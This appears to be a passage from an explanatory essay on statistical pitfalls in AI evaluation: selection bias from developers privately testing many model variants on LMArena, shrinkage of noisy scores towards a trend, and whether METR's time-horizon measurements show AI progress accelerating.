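Singh and colleagues found in a simulation that testing 20 variants and publishing the best would raise a developer's rating by about 50 points. An earlier version had put the gain at about 100. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the earlier figure, arguing that it depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The team said that this bias would disappear as visitors cast fresh votes after the release, and that a benchmark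 should help developers find their best model. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it accused Singh and colleagues of confusing real differences between variants with chance errors in their ratings.

A simple calculation supports the Arena team's account of how much luck inflates the top rating. If 27 equally able variants each receive 3,000 independent votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of each win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/3,000), or 0.91 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 6.9 rating points, so the standard error of each rating is about 6.3 points. The largest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected inflation of the top rating is about 13 points. With 1,000 votes per variant, it would be about 22 points.

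The 50 points are still possible if the variants really differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 has an average measured rating 42 points above the family's mean. By the shrinkage formula, about 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck. The two sides were therefore largely measuring different things, since Singh and colleagues included the benefit of finding a better variant, while the Arena team counted only the error in the winner's rating.

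The calculation ignores ties and uneven opponents, which change how much information each vote provides, and uncertainty in the opponents' own ratings. It also leaves out adaptive overfitting, which may inflate the rating further. A variant that is truly better at winning votes may not be better at other work, as with the version of Llama 4 tuned for voters.

An advantage of 13 points corresponds to winning only 51.9% of votes instead of 50%, but it can decide first place. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would rarely change the leader.

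Selection can also make the ranking unfair, because a developer with a slightly weaker family of models can outrank a rival with a better one by picking from many variants while the rival submits only one. Even if the ratings were accurate, the ranking would favour whoever tested more. The Arena team replied that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew they could run several.

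### What Arena changed

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began giving less weight to votes on frequently shown models in July 2025, which widened its confidence intervals and produced more ties. Since 18 September 2025, it has also marked ratings as preliminary for models that developers first tested anonymously, until those models receive enough fresh votes after public release. If a rating pools old and new votes, the inflation from luck in private testing shrinks gradually. For example, an inflation of 13 points from 3,000 private votes would fall to about 6.5 after 3,000 fresh ones. Counting only the fresh votes would remove the inflation immediately.

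The site also has a rule against the kind of substitution that happened with Llama 4. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a rating listed before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. But developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, as the more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* confirms. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

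Outsiders therefore still don't know how many variants a leader was chosen from. Yang and Chen propose asking instead how many hidden attempts there could have been with a published lead still statistically significant. On an ordinary benchmark, the answer depends on how similar the variants are, as with the ten checkpoints. In their examples, 27 variants of one model required the same margin for significance as 5 to 19 independent ones.

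The similarity between the variants' overall scores is what matters, and it can be much lower than the similarity between their individual answers. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. Across all the questions, the versions' results correlated at 0.90. Their overall scores, which weighted the two benchmarks equally, correlated at only 0.46, because 91% of the chance variation came from the smaller benchmark. The correlation between overall scores also depends on what one treats as random. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the larger benchmark instead of single questions.

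On the older Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model led its nearest rival from another developer by 2.61 standard errors, which is clearly significant for a model tested once. If every pair of hidden variants had scores correlated at 0.56 or more, the lead would still be significant with up to 17 variants, or only 8 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. It would not be significant with 27 variants, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, but a lead of 3.01 standard errors on the newer version of the leaderboard would be.

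## When is a sudden jump in measured capability the start of a faster trend?

One surprising result is rarely enough to show that progress has sped up, because a lucky measurement and the first model on a steeper trend can produce the same score. The scores of later models usually distinguish the possibilities. They tend to return to the old trend line if the result was luck, stay above it but rise at the old rate if the jump was a one-off improvement, and keep rising further above it if progress has sped up.

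The best-known case is the time horizon, a measure of capability from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for its chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

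log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 h 17 min. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

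### Two results and two opposite readings

METR published GPT-5's result in August 2025. When tdo (2025) posted the figures on the forum LessWrong, in *tdko's Shortform*, another user, β-redex, pointed out that the horizon at the stricter success rate of 80% was only 25 minutes. β-redex called this result strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential growth in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. One graph in the scenario had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025.

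β-redex was right to doubt that figure, since the best 80% horizon METR measured for a model from 2025 was still under an hour. But the result counted against one particular curve, not against faster-than-exponential growth in general. The graph was a simplified version of the forecasting model behind the scenario, and one of that model's developers replied that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full version. The 25 minutes also had a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes.

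ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, drew a milder conclusion by looking at the growth rate across models. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress had sped up somewhat, but without the very large jump that had seemed possible.

In December, METR published a 50% time horizon of 4 h 49 min for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, with a 95% interval from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. One forum commenter argued that forecasters were changing their views too much over this one number. The commenter projected where the model would have been if it had improved as fast as Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. Opus 4.5 was 1.3 months ahead of that projection on an index that combines many benchmarks, level with it on SWE-bench, and about a month behind on its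 80% horizon. Only the 50% horizon was far ahead, by 4.5 months, so the commenter put its true value at 3 h 10 min to 3 h 30 min. That projection is also uncertain, because it relied on the difference between just two Sonnet models. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work wrote that they had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### Shrinking a result towards a trend

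The shrinkage formula gives an answer close to the commenter's. The calculation uses doublings instead of hours because horizons grow exponentially. The interval for Opus 4.5 spans about 3.5 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings if the errors are roughly normal on this scale, although the real interval extends further upwards than downwards. The calculation also assumes that the earlier trend predicted 3 hours, with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

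The measured 4 h 49 min is 0.68 doublings above the predicted 3 hours. Multiplying this gap by 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.9²), or 0.24, puts the combined estimate 0.16 doublings above the prediction, at about 3 h 20 min. Its 95% range is from about 1 h 50 min to 6 hours.

A quantity with a trend regresses to that trend, not to its past average. Shrinking the result towards the average horizon of the previous two years' models would have meant predicting a fall that nobody had reason to expect. For the same reason, 3 h 20 min is too low if the trend has steepened. GPT-5 came out about three and a half months before Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon gives about 3 h 15 min with a doubling time of 210 days, and about 4 hours with one of 135 days. Using 4 hours as the prediction raises the combined estimate to about 4 h 10 min.

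The Opus 4.5 result does little to settle which trend is right. With the same standard deviations, a measurement of 4 h 49 min is about 1.2 times as likely under a trend that predicted 4 hours as under one that predicted 3 hours. A forecaster who had thought the two trends equally likely should now give the steeper one a probability of about 55%.

### What happened after Opus 4.5

In February 2026, METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and, on the same day, one of about 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, slightly less than for the earlier GPT-5.2. Readers could have concluded that progress was accelerating sharply or that it had stopped, depending on which model they looked at. In March, METR reduced the Opus 4.6 figure to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting.

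*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that soon looked too low. In January, Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. This was already above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December would require a doubling about every 3.3 months, slightly faster than the doubling about every 3.6 months in *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis that put recent growth at tenfold a year.

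Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The stronger evidence was that the model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. AI agents elsewhere had also written a C compiler and a web browser, which would have taken a person weeks or months.

By November, METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Progress was less clear on the tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed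 evaluations useful, though newer models came closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier.

Forecasters who expected faster growth after Opus 4.5 were therefore right about the direction. This doesn't show that the model's true horizon was 4 h 49 min, or that its result alone justified much confidence in their forecast. The later results would have supported a steeper trend even if METR had measured Opus 4.5 at 3 hours.

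### A line through record-setters

METR and Epoch AI have usually drawn their trend lines through models that set a record when they came out. Because these models were selected for their high scores, luck has probably inflated those scores somewhat, as it does the top score on a leaderboard. If luck inflates every record by the same proportion, the line moves up on a log scale but keeps its slope, so the doubling time doesn't change.

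If the inflation grows over time, the measured trend is steeper than the true one. Suppose horizons truly double every 4.0 months, which makes six doublings in two years. If the inflation grows by half a doubling over the same period, the records show 6.5 doublings, and the measured doubling time is 24/6.5, or 3.7 months. Growing inflation is plausible because the measurements have become noisier. METR's intervals used to extend by a factor of about 2 in each direction, but for Opus 4.6 the upper limit was more than five times the estimate.

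Errors in the analysis can have the same effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the curve-fitting mistake had raised recent models' horizons more than earlier models'. Correcting it lowered the recent figures by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If an error of this size built up over two years, it would make a true doubling time of 4.0 months look like 3.8.

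None of this comes close to explaining the drop in doubling time from seven months to the recent 3.6. To do so, the inflation would have to grow about ninefold over two years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also found the rate much more robust than the individual horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in the human working times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis did not test whether METR's strongest professionals had worked on the hardest tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

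### Evidence for a real change of pace

A curve with a bend nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, especially if the analyst picks the date of the bend after seeing the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early results, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next result and repeated these steps.

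Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon, an index of many benchmarks and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The broad conclusions also held when Epoch AI used all the main numbered releases from three large developers instead of only the record-setting models, so the acceleration is unlikely to be a result of selecting the highest scores.

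The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its results best, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the speedup was a lucky measurement, but it is weaker evidence that AI was improving faster at other tasks.

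Business figures are a less direct check, and the combined growth rate of several companies can rise even if none of them starts growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Growth rose partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, made up an increasing share of the total.

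The scale can also create an apparent change of pace. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, and the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in between may come from crossing this easy range. The easy range can't explain fast growth after that, because difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time for longer tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI has units of equal size, so nobody can say how large a jump in capability was.

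### Can METR's data show which curve comes next?

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2. The curves match the data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The table gives the average predicted dates for 50% horizons of one month and 125 years.

| Growth curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
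|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that some of these curves would probably fit worse if the data went back to 2019. When the analysis included the earlier results, the four curves still fit about equally well, though a single smooth curve fit poorly around a visible bend in the data.

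The objection is sound, but it doesn't address whether progress has already sped up. Under the exponential curve, the recent doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), clearly shorter than the old seven months. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident that the pace increased without knowing whether it will keep increasing. Whether it will matters more for forecasts several years out, and a forecaster's answer depends mostly on what they already believed.

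### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, measured on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR also estimated that the pace of improvement in capabilities more broadly had roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Even the low end would be a real acceleration, but the interval includes both modest and dramatic changes.

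Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump with the model Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, could also explain the results from the public models alone. It doesn't fit the results once the unreleased models are included. Outsiders can check only part of this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

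METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. An acceleration is more credible when it has a known cause large enough to produce it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast to double overall progress, since computing power also limits progress and new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The match is encouraging but uncertain, because Cotra's figure depends on a simple economic model and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

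### Acting on a single result

Whether a best-of-many result is good evidence depends on the risk in question. If a model genuinely completes a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts, it can do the task, even if it fails a retest. This matters when an attacker can try repeatedly and recognize success. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating to rule out false successes.

The same result is poor evidence of typical performance. A model that completes a task 20% of the time has a 74% chance of at least one success in six runs. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time but only four of them reliably, so the larger number would mislead a company deciding whether to let it do such work unsupervised.

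Waiting for more results reduces the risk of reacting to noise, but the delay matters more when growth is fast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold during a six-month wait, compared with 1.8-fold at the old rate. Waiting also may not give a clear answer, because an evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, METR skips some models, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

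A single noisy result should seldom decide the matter. In the example above, the Opus 4.5 measurement raised the probability of a steeper trend from 50% to about 55%. A precaution worth taking at 55% was probably worth taking at 50%, particularly if it requires few resources and is easy to reverse.
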